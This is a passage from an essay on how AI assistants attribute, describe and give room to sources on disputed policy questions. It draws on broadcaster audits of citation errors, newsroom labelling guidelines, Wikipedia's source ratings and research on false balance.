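5. Otherwise, state it plainly and add a link.

The table applies this to four invented sentences about a rent cap.

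| Kind of sentence | Poor version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontested fact | The tenants' union claims that the city's median rent rose by 6% last year. | The city's median rent rose by 6% last year. |
| Disputed estimate | The old cap reduced the number of rental homes by 10%. | The landlords' association estimates that the old cap reduced the number of rental homes by 10%. A university study found no clear effect. |
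| Forecast | A new cap will raise rents for new tenants by 8%. | The landlords' association forecasts that a new cap would raise rents for new tenants by 8% over five years, assuming that construction falls by a third. |
| Value judgement | The new cap is fair to landlords. | The new cap would let landlords raise rents by 5% a year, two points more than current inflation. The mayor calls this fair, while the landlords' association says owners should be free to set their own rents. |

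The assistant can state the median rent without naming a source because the union took it from the census and nobody disputes it. If the union had calculated the figure by surveying its own members, the assistant should credit the union, but still avoid the verb "claims".

The estimate of lost rental homes is harder to handle. Wikipedia's rule treats both findings as opinions, which is safe but somewhat crude, because one study may be much better than the other. If the association counted only its own members' properties and the university counted every home in the city, the assistant should say so, because naming the two sides tells readers that there is a dispute but doesn't help them judge it.

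AI assistants often leave out the uncertainty when they report a forecast. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, gives an example from the Myanmar earthquake. Gemini wrote that the US Geological Survey had estimated that the death toll could exceed 10,000. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE objected that the survey's model had given a 35% probability of between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. Gemini named the forecaster correctly but left out the probability, which would have told readers how seriously to take the number. Some statements about the future don't need to be credited to a forecaster, such as that a law takes effect in January.

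Replacing a judgement with facts often isn't enough, as the sentence about fairness shows. The 5% limit and the inflation rate help readers decide whether the cap is fair, but someone who asks that question also wants to know what the disagreement is about. In this case, people disagree about what owners are entitled to charge.

### Too little credit

When an assistant repeats an advocate's position without naming the advocate, it presents that position as its own. The EBU study found clear cases of this in answers about public policy. When the Canadian broadcaster Radio-Canada asked Copilot how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot answered that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners. This was the White House's explanation, and several economists had refuted it. When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot answered that membership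 offered the best security guarantees in modern history. Its source was an interview with a politician, Alexandr Vondra.

Neither answer looks partisan. The tariff answer reads like a description of a formula, and many readers would agree with Vondra about NATO. An assistant that watches only for angry or extreme language would miss both.

Journalists in the study judged that 6% of answers had significant problems in separating opinion from fact, with little difference between the four assistants. That rate probably understates the problem for policy questions, because the questions also included factual ones such as where Elon Musk is from and how many countries would host the World Cup. The journalists' standards may have varied, since the rate ranged from 1% to 17% between broadcasters. The BBC's own results suggest that assistants were improving, as the share of answers with this problem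 fell from 12% in December 2024 to 3% in the middle of 2025.

### Too much credit

Suppose every study of a city's rent cap finds that sitting tenants paid less under it. Writing "Tenants' groups say that sitting tenants paid less" is accurate, but it makes a well-supported finding look like one side's talking point. Readers who dislike tenants' groups may reject the finding because it is credited to them, as people resisted sound economic arguments when they thought ChatGPT belonged to the other party.

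Crediting every claim to a source also protects the assistant from being wrong. "The landlords' association says a cap will reduce construction by a third" is true as long as the association says so, even if construction falls by only a tenth. A company that scored its assistant on the share of true sentences would therefore reward it for reporting who said what without ever assessing the evidence. A user who asked whether a cap would reduce construction would get a list of positions and no answer.

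However, there is a reasonable case for assistants to credit more claims to their sources than Wikipedia does. Millions of people may rely on the same assistant, so if it wrongly treats a disputed claim as settled, it misleads them all in the same direction. A reader who knows where a number comes from can at least decide whether to trust it.

The assistant can avoid much of this conflict by crediting a fact to whoever produced it rather than to an advocate who repeated it. "Census figures show that the median rent rose by 6%" lets a sceptical reader check the number and doesn't make it look partisan. "The tenants' union says the median rent rose by 6%" is less informative and gives readers who distrust the union a reason to dismiss the number. If a finding is disputed, the assistant can name the source and then add its own assessment, for instance that three independent studies found smaller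 effects. How much space to give each finding is a separate decision.

Audits of assistants have concentrated on missing or false credit, so there is little evidence about how often assistants credit facts unnecessarily.

### Why a link is not attribution

A link alone doesn't tell readers who is making a claim or whether the assistant accepts it. If an assistant writes that a rent cap will reduce construction by a third and links to a newspaper article, readers have to open the article to discover that the newspaper was quoting the landlords' association, and most won't. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*), and people may overstate how often they do.

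A link doesn't show that the assistant took the claim from the linked page. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who traced what happens inside a model as it answers from retrieved documents. They found that whether the model adds a citation can be separated from where it got the statement. So a model could, in principle, write a sentence from memory and attach a page on the same subject. The paper also describes a test of seven models by Wu and colleagues, in which the cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of responses. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. Those models are old and the questions were medical, so the percentages are a poor guide to current answers about policy.

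Naming a source without linking to it tells readers who supposedly made a claim but doesn't let them check it. In the EBU study, 54% of Gemini's answers contained incorrect or unverifiable statements about their sources, such as "according to" a broadcaster with no link to anything the broadcaster had published. No other assistant's figure exceeded 4%. The journalists in the study had asked the assistants to use material from the journalists' own organisations where possible, and the EBU suspects that Gemini complied just by mentioning the organisation's name. An assistant asked to "use conservative sources" or "use union research" might also just name them, although the study didn't test such requests.

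An assistant should name the source of a disputed claim in the sentence itself, so that every reader sees whose claim it is, and add a link for the few who want to check it.

### Naming the right source

The publication that carries a claim may not be the right source to credit. If a newspaper runs an opinion article by the director of a landlords' association, writing "the newspaper reports" gives the association's argument the newspaper's authority. Wikipedia's essay on in-text attribution, which has no official standing, sensibly advises crediting an opinion article to its author and any organisation the author represents, and an advertisement to the organisation behind it. It also advises against crediting a database such as JSTOR for articles it only hosts.

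Assistants often credit claims to the wrong source. In answers about the Los Angeles fires, Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis showing that climate change had raised the risk of fire, but the statement came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of the Hungarian leader Viktor Orbán, though SVT had only reported what critics said.

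An assistant can also name the right organisation but misquote it. During a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, the general secretary of the Unite union complained of "savage pay cuts". Perplexity quoted her as saying "drastic pay reductions". It also attributed a quotation to the city council, the other side in the dispute, that the journalists couldn't find anywhere. Of the 1,053 answers in the study that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them.

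Crediting a claim to a source that didn't make it can be worse than giving no source. An unsupported claim about wages misleads people about wages, but an invented quotation from a union or a council also misleads them about what that organization believes.

An assistant can also misattribute a claim by treating a source's silence as a position. When Perplexity found nothing on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute, it concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one. An assistant could make the same mistake by reporting that a party opposes rent control when its platform doesn't mention it.

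Crediting a source is harder when an assistant answers without searching. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *AI News Audit* (2026) tested four models on 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search turned off, and all four showed extensive knowledge of current events. An assistant that can supply a disputed figure but not its source should search for the source. If it can't search, it should tell the user it can't identify the source instead of naming a likely think tank.

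### How accurate are the citations?

The two best-known tests date from 2025. For Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. It chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

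The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT identified the wrong article 134 times in 200 attempts but expressed doubt only 15 times. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. Some tools linked to copies on Yahoo News or AOL instead of the original publisher's page.

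This test measured whether a tool could trace a quotation to its source. An assistant answering a policy question instead starts with pages it has found and writes sentences from them, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how often citations in ordinary answers are false. The researchers also ran each query only once. But an assistant does have to trace a claim when a user asks, "Who said that?", and on this evidence the tools of early 2025 would often have given a confident wrong answer.

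The EBU study was closer to ordinary use. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions in 14 languages. Their journalists assessed 2,709 answers and found that 45% had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
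|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini accounts for much of the overall sourcing figure, but the other three assistants still average 18%. The broadcasters have a stake in the results, because they want AI companies to give them more control over their content and more prominent links. If the published examples are typical, their journalists also knew which assistant had written each answer. But they were well placed to notice when an assistant misrepresented their own reporting.

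The EBU was still quoting these figures at a United Nations event in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Suzgun, Shen and colleagues provide more recent evidence in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026). Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC reporting. Four scored above 90%. In a smaller test without answer options, scores fell by about 16 points on average.

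More than 70% of the errors arose because the chatbot found no useful page or found one with different details. When it had the right page, it almost always extracted the right answer. Only 1.5% of errors came from dropping a qualifier, such as whether a law was proposed or enacted. That's encouraging, but the questions were about particular facts. A model has more chances to lose a qualifier or a speaker's name when it condenses a long advocacy report into a paragraph.

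In Suzgun and colleagues' study of six chatbots, those that cited sources more often weren't always more accurate. GPT-5 included a link in 97.8% of its answers and got 85.0% right, while Gemini 3 Pro included one in 84.7% and got 93.7% right. Six chatbots are too few to detect a moderate relationship between citation and accuracy, but these two show that frequent links are no substitute for checking them. The researchers scored accuracy without considering which page an answer cited, so their results don't show how many links supported the answers.

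Before crediting a claim to anyone, an assistant should reopen the page, find the passage, and confirm who is speaking and with what qualifications. If the passage quotes somebody else, the assistant should credit that person. If the passage isn't there, the assistant should remove the credit and either find another source or drop the claim, because deleting only the name would leave an unsupported claim stated as fact.

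## How should an assistant describe a source?

Naming the right source helps only readers who know what that source is. Most people can guess what a landlords' association wants, but fewer know what the Brookings Institution is. An assistant has to decide what description to add to the name, usually a clause or less.

### Four kinds of label

An assistant that cites a report arguing against a higher minimum wage, for example, can describe the publisher by its ideology, function, funding or stake in the question.

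| Kind of label | Example | What readers learn | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology | "a conservative think tank" | Which side the group usually takes | The group may break with its side on this question, and the word varies in meaning from place to place |
| Function | "a trade association" | What sort of body it is | A bland term such as "research institute" can hide lobbying |
| Funding | "funded by restaurant owners" | Who pays for the work | Readers may assume that donors dictated the findings |
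| Stake | "whose members would have to pay the higher wage" | What the group stands to gain or lose | It can suggest bad faith, and the assistant may get the interest wrong |

NPR's ombudsman wrote in *Can We See Some ID* that the label "liberal" or "conservative" is sometimes enough but more often gives very little information. One example was a 2017 interview about Donald Trump's economic policies with Stephen Moore of the Heritage Foundation. NPR told listeners that Moore worked for Heritage and advised Republicans. It didn't mention that he had advised Trump himself, or that Heritage had, by Moore's own account, heavily influenced parts of Trump's proposed budget. Listeners who heard only "conservative" would not have known that Moore was commenting on proposals his employer had helped shape.

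"Liberal" and "conservative" also mean different things in different places. When Bloomberg News started in 1990, its editor-in-chief told reporters to avoid both words except when politicians used them about themselves, partly because Bloomberg had readers in many countries. The American Press Institute, which advises newsrooms, describes this rule and adds that someone considered liberal in one part of the United States might be a moderate in another. Assistants have users in many countries too, including Australia, where the Liberal Party is on the centre-right.

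An ideology label is most useful when a source makes a value judgement. If someone calls a rent cap unjust, the label "libertarian" suggests the principle behind the objection.

Labels that describe a source's function are safer but can tell readers little. "Nonpartisan" is the worst of them. The Journalist's Resource, which helps reporters use research, warns in a 2016 tip sheet that US law sets few criteria for the term and that a nonpartisan group can still lean one way. It also cites a *New York Times* investigation of think tanks from that year. The *Times* found that Brookings had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from a property developer, made one of the developer's executives a senior fellow, and praised the developer's $8 billion project in San Francisco. It also found that a scholar at the conservative American Enterprise Institute was a Verizon employee and lobbied Congress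 against new rules for internet providers. Calling either organization a "think tank" would have been accurate but would not have told readers about these corporate ties.

Funding labels depend on what groups disclose. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* scored the top 50 US think tanks on five yes-or-no questions about transparency and found only nine that were fully transparent. Quincy is a think tank that argues for less American military involvement abroad, and its database covers money from governments and Pentagon contractors, so it wouldn't show who paid for a study of rent caps. An assistant that mentions whatever funding it can find will name donors for the open groups and make the secretive ones seem free of donor influence. If funding matters to the question, the assistant should also mention when a group doesn't name its donors.

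It is usually best to describe a source by its stake in the issue, which readers on either side can use, but an incomplete description can mislead them. When former CIA director James Woolsey discussed Trump's first 100 days on NPR, listeners learned that he had advised Trump's transition team, which suggests he was sympathetic to Trump, but not that he had quit amid tensions with the incoming administration.

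### What newsrooms ask of their reporters

The BBC has the most specific rule. Its *Impartiality* guidelines say that producers should not assume contributors are unbiased, and may need to give the affiliations, funding or viewpoints of people from charities, think tanks and universities. The test is whether the audience would be misled without this information. DeSmog's *BBC Updates Editorial Guidelines to Improve Scrutiny of Thinktank Pundits* (2019) reports that the BBC first added think tanks to the rule that year, after repeated complaints about commentators from free-market groups. DeSmog, which investigates opponents of climate policy, had an interest in the change. The 2019 wording was firmer, stating that such information "should be made available" when relevant. The current version says only that giving it "may be necessary", though it now also covers individual scientists, journalists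 and, on occasion, people describing their own experiences.

The BBC's test works well for an assistant. A landlords' forecast needs a label because readers would be misled if they took it for a neutral one, but a census figure that the landlords copied correctly wouldn't mislead them without a label.

In August 2016, NPR's standards editor told reporters to ask experts who funds their work, who paid for the study, whether their organisation takes money from a company with an interest in the issue, and whether they are lobbying on it. Reporters were to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The ombudsman's office then reviewed six months of NPR's main news programmes, up to February 2017, and judged that about 40% of references to the most-quoted think tanks didn't give listeners enough information to understand the expert's bias. That figure rests on one office's judgement, and much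 of the period came soon after the new guidance. Still, the online reports did much better than the broadcasts, which suggests that lack of time was part of the problem. An assistant doesn't have that constraint, so it should give readers enough information to understand a source's bias.

*Why is Steve Bannon on NPR?* (NHPR, 2025), a column by NPR's public editor, uses a more recent label for Heritage, "the think tank behind Project 2025". Project 2025 is a 900-page plan for a conservative administration. Naming something a group has done is more informative than placing the group on a political scale, as long as the action is relevant to the question. This label is useful in an answer about Trump's staffing of federal agencies, but in an answer about rent control it would mostly signal whether the reader should like Heritage.

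The big news agencies rely on more general rules. The Associated Press (2024) requires reporters to show why a source is credible, which encourages them to give the source's credentials rather than its interests. For anonymous sources, they must also describe the source's motive when relevant, but a named lobbyist's motive surely matters as much. Reuters' *Standards & Values* asks for as much context and detail as possible about every source. An older Reuters handbook, from 2008, suggests that reporters ask themselves, "Why are they telling me this?"

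Reuters also requires journalists to identify the outside group that supplied a video, as in "Greenpeace Video", rather than simply call it a "handout". An assistant that writes "a study found" about a trade association's report makes the mistake this rule is meant to prevent.

### Does the press label one side more often?

Conservatives have long complained that journalists label the right more readily than the left. The Stream's *The AP Stylebook Has Biased Words*, an opinion article on a conservative Christian site, argues that journalists often write "right wing", against the Associated Press's advice, but mostly avoid "left wing". CUNY's *AP updates*, a vocabulary guide from a New York journalism school, confirms that advice, listing "right-wing" among the terms to replace with more precise descriptions. But The Stream's article gives no counts, so it can't show that reporters break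 the rule more often for one side. NPR's 40% can't show this either, because it is a single figure for think tanks of every leaning.

A fair comparison would have to use rates. Suppose a newspaper writes "conservative" before a group's name 60 times a year and "liberal" 30 times. If it mentions conservative groups 120 times and liberal ones 60 times, it labels both half the time. The comparison would also have to allow for what groups call themselves. Heritage calls itself conservative, while a group with equally firm views on the left may call itself nonpartisan. A reporter who repeats each group's own description will therefore label the right more often without meaning to, and readers would still get the impression that only one side has an ideology.

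### Biased sources on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's guideline on sources does not require them to be neutral. Editors can use a biased source if it has editorial control, a reputation for checking facts and enough independence from the subject. Its bias may be a reason to name the author in the text, as in "the Marxist economist Harry Magdoff".

Since 2018, editors have also kept a "perennial sources list", which records what they decided about sources that come up for debate again and again. It sorts them by reliability, with no category for bias:

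- Generally reliable sources include the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Guardian* and Amnesty International.
- Marginally reliable sources, on which editors have reached no consensus or attach conditions, include *National Review* and *Salon*.
- Generally unreliable sources include the conservative *Federalist* and the progressive *Daily Kos*.
- Deprecated sources, which editors generally may not use, include Newsmax and Occupy Democrats.

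A separate blacklist covers sites that people have persistently abused, usually by inserting links to them.

A source's rating can depend on the subject. In 2024, after a two-month discussion among 120 editors, Wikipedia rated the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict but kept it as a reliable source on American hate groups. More than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the decision. Whether or not the decision was right, rating a source by subject suits policy questions better than giving it a single score, since a union, for example, may keep excellent records of wages but know little about inflation.

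Critics see a political slant in the ratings. Editors rate *The Nation*, a left-wing magazine, as generally reliable, but *National Review*, its nearest equivalent on the right, as only marginally reliable. They also consider Fox News unreliable on politics and science but accept the liberal channel MS NOW. They have both deprecated and blacklisted the Heritage Foundation. After editors banned most uses of the *Daily Mail* in 2017, an editorial in *The Times* of London suggested that they disliked the *Mail*'s opinions more than its errors.

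Wikipedia's defenders reply that editors debate each case in public and give reasons. Editors faulted Fox News, among other things, for playing down the COVID-19 pandemic and reporting that British cities had "no-go zones" for non-Muslims. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales defended the *Mail* decision by saying that the paper ran untrue stories. Editors have also rejected several left-wing sites and accepted conservative newspapers such as the *Daily Telegraph*.

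That reply shows that editors are willing to reject left-leaning sources and accept right-leaning ones, but not that they hold both to the same standard. To find out, someone would have to check a sample of factual claims from *The Nation* and *National Review* and compare the error rates. The research Dolan described gives the critics some support, because it found that Wikipedia's news sources lean liberal even after accounting for reliability.

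An assistant could therefore learn more from the reasons given in these debates than from the verdicts. It also shouldn't treat a low rating as a ban. Wikipedia allows even deprecated sources to be used for uncontroversial descriptions of themselves, and Heritage is the obvious source for what Heritage proposes.

### Ratings an assistant could borrow

Four services have rated enough outlets that an assistant might be tempted to rely on their ratings. AllSides rates political leaning, using reviews by its editors and "blind" surveys in which people judge articles without knowing who published them. Its ratings can change. The Associated Press moved from Left to Lean Left after a review in May 2026, according to AllSides' *Associated Press* page. In April, an assistant using the AllSides rating would have called the agency left-wing, while one using Yang's audience-based scores would have called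 it centrist.

Ad Fontes Media rates outlets for both political leaning and reliability. According to its *NPR Website Bias and Reliability*, panels of one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one centrist analyst score samples of an outlet's work. Reliability scores run from 0 to 64, with scores above 36 generally good and scores below 24 generally problematic. A score between 24 and 36 can mean that an outlet publishes a lot of opinion or that its quality varies widely, so an assistant that described a 30 as "mixed reliability" could malign an accurate opinion magazine.

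Media Bias/Fact Check rates an outlet's leaning by comparing its positions with definitions of left and right in 16 policy areas, including taxes, abortion and immigration. Combining these comparisons into one score loses information. A libertarian magazine that wants low taxes and open borders could be rated as centrist, though both views are far from moderate.

Models appear better at predicting an outlet's political leaning from memory than its factual reliability. Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, gave five models an outlet's name and asked them to predict its rating from Media Bias/Fact Check. The best model placed outlets on the left, in the centre or on the right with 87% accuracy. On factual reliability (low, mixed or high), the best accuracy was 56.5%, slightly below the 57.1% from answering "high" every time. When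 the researchers instead asked GPT-3.5 a series of questions about each outlet and trained a simple classifier on the answers, accuracy on reliability rose to about 81%. Performance was better for popular and American outlets.

These models are old, and current ones probably contain more information about news outlets. But the pattern is still concerning, because a model with better information about an outlet's politics than about its accuracy is more likely to supply the political label, which is less useful. The weakness with obscure outlets also matters because readers need the most help with those.

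NewsGuard's journalists score each site's reliability against nine criteria. The company has become a political target. In November 2024, days before Trump named him to lead the US communications regulator, Brendan Carr wrote to four large technology companies about their work with NewsGuard. The Federal Trade Commission began investigating NewsGuard in 2025, and NewsGuard sued the commission in February 2026, arguing that the commission was violating the company's right to free speech. An assistant that relied on one rating company would be exposed to that company's disputes and to any pressure on it to change its ratings.

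The rating services broadly agree about sources' political leaning, but their reliability ratings have no independent check, and the services rarely cover groups such as a landlords' association. An assistant can reasonably treat a poor rating as a reason to check a source more carefully, but it should then tell the reader what it found, such as who owns the site, instead of repeating the score.

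### A symmetry rule

An assistant can catch many unfair labels by testing each one before using it. It lists the facts that justify the label, then imagines an organisation on the other side about which the same facts are true. If it would describe that organisation differently, or not label it at all, it should change the first label.

A 2026 Fox News article on chatbot bias fails the test. It calls the Media Research Center "right-leaning" and *The Atlantic* a "liberal magazine". "Leaning" suggests a mild tilt, but the Media Research Center is a campaign group that exists to fight what it sees as liberal bias in the media. A writer who applied the rule would call it "conservative".

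Function labels can also fail the test. The Daily Signal, which the Heritage Foundation founded, complained that an Associated Press article on school vouchers quoted an official of the School Superintendents Association, and it called the association a "government employee union". The association is a professional body for people who run school districts, and few writers would call a similar body for sheriffs a union. The Daily Signal also noted that the official co-chaired NoVouchers.org, which is a good stake label. It further objected that foundations it considers left-leaning fund the AP's education coverage, which the AP discloses in a footnote. An assistant that repeats this objection should add that Heritage campaigns for school choice.

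The table applies the rule to three organisations that publish studies of chatbots.

| Organisation | Label | Same facts on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Media Research Center | A conservative group that campaigns against what it sees as liberal media bias | Media Matters is a progressive group that campaigns against what it sees as conservative misinformation |
| America First Policy Institute | A think tank that former officials of Trump's first administration founded | The Center for American Progress is a think tank that Bill Clinton's former chief of staff founded |
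| NewsGuard | A company that sells ratings of news sites, including for use with chatbots | A conservative company that sold such ratings would get the same description |

NewsGuard's critics would add "left-leaning" to its label. The rule allows this only if the addition is based on the kind of fact that would also justify labeling a conservative company "right-leaning". Lower average scores for right-wing sites aren't enough, because they could reflect either NewsGuard's slant or the sites' accuracy.

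The rule has limits. Whoever applies it has to decide which facts count as the same, and someone who thinks of Brookings as simply mainstream won't look for its counterpart. Some organisations have no close counterpart. Symmetry also doesn't make a label useful, since calling everyone an "advocacy group" is even-handed but uninformative. For loaded terms such as "far-left" and "far-right", AllSides' *Balanced Writing Standards and Word Choices* sensibly recommends describing a group's positions instead.

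A developer could check for lopsided labels by swapping names, as researchers have done with news outlets. It would write several hundred short policy reports, attribute each one first to a conservative group and then to a matching progressive group, and ask the assistant to summarise both versions. The informative pairs are those in which only one group gets an ideology label. Suppose the conservative group gets the label in 30 of 40 such pairs. If the assistant treated the two sides alike, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 450 tests.

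### Judging the speaker instead of the evidence

The main objection to source labels is that they encourage readers to dismiss an argument because of who makes it. The objection has some merit, since people in one experiment resisted sound economics after reading that ChatGPT favoured the other party. Groups that study chatbot bias are a good test of whether an assistant can describe a source without inviting that reaction.

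Some of the evidence in the Fox News article would be weak no matter who presented it. The Media Research Center reported that in January ChatGPT denied that Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist shot dead in September 2025, had been assassinated. The answer was badly wrong, but a model relying on older training data without searching would make the same mistake about any recent death. Fox itself asked three chatbots a single question about one Democratic Senate candidate, Graham Platner, and objected that they left out its own report on his old Reddit posts. That is a very small sample, and Fox has an interest in being cited. Google replied that Gemini is designed not to favour any ideology or candidate.

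The center's broader claim, that chatbots rely disproportionately on left-wing media, has much better support. Yang and other academic researchers found that the outlets assistants cite lean left. Anomify, a data company with no obvious political position, found a similar tilt in the opinions models express. According to The New York Sun's *Researchers Say AI Chatbots by Google, OpenAI, Others Overwhelmingly Favor Left-Wing Political Perspectives* (2025), Anomify made models choose between opposing statements in eight categories and ran each prompt 100 times. Most models favoured the progressive statements over the conservative ones. Forced choices don't show which sources a model would cite, so Anomify's result is evidence about a related question.

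A reader told only that "a conservative group says chatbots are biased" might reject a claim that is largely right. Without the label, the reader would mistake the Media Research Center's most dramatic examples for the findings of a neutral research body. An assistant can avoid both problems by citing the best evidence for each claim. It could write that several academic audits found more citations of left-leaning than right-leaning outlets, and that the Media Research Center, a conservative group that campaigns against liberal media bias, concludes that chatbots can't be trusted. Conservative and progressive readers can then both accept the finding and judge the conclusion for themselves.

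## How much room should each side get?

An assistant can credit and describe every source fairly and still mislead people by giving one side four paragraphs and the other a single sentence. It needs a rule for dividing up an answer, and if nobody chooses one it will follow one by accident. Four rules have serious arguments behind them, and all four fit the same formula:

room for a view = length of the answer × the view's share of whatever the rule counts.

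They differ in whether they count sides, reliable sources, experts or members of the public.

### Four rules

Under equal room, every side gets the same number of words. The assistant doesn't have to judge who is right, so it has fewer chances to introduce a political slant, and anyone can check the result by counting. The main objection is false balance, or presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one. Equal room also encourages people to manufacture disputes. For example, if one dissenting expert is enough to get half of every answer, an industry facing clear evidence against it has a reason to hire one.

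Wikipedia's rule, due weight, gives each significant view room in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources. The number of editors or members of the public who hold the view doesn't count. "Room" includes word count, level of detail, placement and pictures. Views that only a tiny minority holds usually get none, except in articles about those views. Under a test that Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales suggested in 2003, standard reference works should support a majority view, and an editor should be able to name prominent supporters of a significant minority view. A view with extremely few supporters doesn't belong in the main article under this test, even if it is true. The best argument for due weight is that it gives minorities a hearing without making them look larger than they are. The main objection is that the choice of which sources count as reliable largely determines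 how much room each view gets.

A third option is to give each view space in proportion to the share of experts who hold it. Few options work better on technical matters, since most readers can't weigh the studies themselves. But experts have authority over only part of a policy question. An economist can estimate what a carbon tax would cost a poor household but has no special authority to say how much that household ought to pay. Most policy questions also lack a good survey of experts.

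The last rule gives each view space in proportion to its public support. Voters have to live with the policy, and an assistant with millions of users shouldn't leave out what half of them think. But the public can be wrong about facts. The BBC Trust's *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's coverage of science* (2011) cites a 2008 survey in which 97% of specialists in atmospheric physics considered human activity a significant cause of rising temperatures. In a British poll two years later, one person in five said that any climate change was not caused by humans. The rule would give a fifth of an answer about the causes of warming to a view that hardly any specialists share.

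### Due impartiality at the BBC

British broadcasters work under a standard called "due impartiality". Ofcom, the UK's broadcasting regulator, defines impartiality as not favouring one side over another, and "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and the programme. Broadcasters therefore don't have to divide time equally or include every argument, and editors decide what is appropriate for each subject.

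In 2010 the BBC Trust, then the BBC's governing body, asked the geneticist Steve Jones to review the BBC's science coverage. Jones praised most of it but thought editors applied the impartiality rules too rigidly and gave marginal opinions too much attention, for example on the MMR vaccine, genetically modified crops and climate change. He cited a *Newsnight* discussion of an inquiry that had cleared a group of climate scientists of dishonesty. A prominent climate change denier spoke first, last and for the longest time.

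Senior people at the BBC disagreed about whether science needed different treatment. Helen Boaden, the director of BBC News, thought the same criteria should apply to science as to politics or sport. She pointed out that it had been legitimate to report that some people in Africa blamed witchcraft for HIV, because the belief was part of the story. Jana Bennett, a former head of science, worried that audiences were so used to balance on the BBC that they would assume both views in a science report deserved equal weight. Boaden's example doesn't really conflict with this concern, because a reporter can say that some people blame witchcraft for HIV without presenting it as a possible cause.

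The BBC had already added "due weight" to its guidelines in 2010, and the Trust agreed with Jones that programmes should not give opinion and evidence equal weight. But practice changed slowly: in 2014 Jones accused BBC News of failing to act on his findings (Ponsford, 2014, *BBC News sticking two fingers up to management*). In 2017 the *Today* programme interviewed Lord Lawson, a former chancellor who chaired a climate-sceptic lobby group, and Ofcom later ruled that the programme had broken broadcasting rules by not challenging him enough.

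In September 2018, the BBC sent its journalists formal guidance on climate change, which Hickman (2018) published in *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change*. Under the guidance, journalists did not need a "denier" to balance a report that the climate is changing, just as they wouldn't invite someone to deny a football result. But sceptics might belong in debates about how fast the climate will change or what governments should do, as long as journalists told the audience whom they represented.

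Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the BBC, complained that the broadcaster had examined Donald Trump without commissioning an "equally aggressive" look at Kamala Harris. Prospect's *The BBC has bigger impartiality problems than its coverage of Trump* sides with the news executive who rejected the complaint. Applying the same standard to two politicians can produce more criticism of one than the other, in a broadcast or in an assistant's answer. The magazine Documentary reports that the BBC's 2025 guidelines place impartiality above accuracy. Editors who took that ranking literally could repeat the mistakes that Jones described.

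### What false balance does to readers

Concern about false balance is older than the Jones review. Boykoff and Boykoff argued in 2004 that American newspapers' habit of quoting both sides had distorted their coverage of global warming. But they were criticizing what newspapers printed, and for years there was little research on how such coverage affected readers. In studies on coverage of the supposed link between vaccines and autism, people who read balanced articles overestimated how much experts disagree. Two studies on other subjects had mixed results.

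Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether balance misleads people even when they know how many experts are on each side. In one experiment, 393 Americans read a statement about economics and saw a table showing what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some saw only the table, while others also saw a comment from one economist on each side, with a clear explanation of how Koehler had chosen them.

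The panel largely agreed on two of the four statements, one about a carbon tax and one about higher taxi fares at busy times. It was divided on the other two, about automation and the minimum wage. On the carbon tax, 93% agreed that it would reduce emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel economy standards for cars, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed.

People who saw the paired comments perceived much less agreement on the statements that most economists accepted, although the correct percentages were on the same screen. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on statements that divided economists. Koehler suggests several explanations, including that people don't allow enough for how examples were chosen.

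Similar experiments with film reviews found smaller effects when people could skim the comments (0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations) than when they had to rate each one (0.59). In the experiment that required ratings, people who saw one glowing and one hostile review estimated the average score of well-reviewed films at 84 out of 100, compared with 89 for those who saw only a summary of the scores. All these experiments measured what people thought the experts believed, so they don't show that false balance changes people's own opinions of a carbon tax.

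Imundo and Rapp (2021) ran three later experiments on climate change. Contrarian views lowered people's estimates of expert agreement even when the consensus view appeared beside them, and the contrarian's expertise made no difference. However, people gave the contrarians less weight when a statement emphasised the broad expert consensus, according to Northwestern's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting*.

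Imundo and Rapp's result is compatible with Koehler's, in which exact percentages did not prevent the distortion, if a statement of consensus reduces the distortion without eliminating it. Koehler added a pair of comments to a table, while Imundo and Rapp added a statement of consensus to material that already included a contrarian. An assistant that quotes one economist from each side should therefore report how many others agree with each. If the split is 93 to 2, it would do better not to present the quotations as a matching pair.

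### A carbon tax in 300 words

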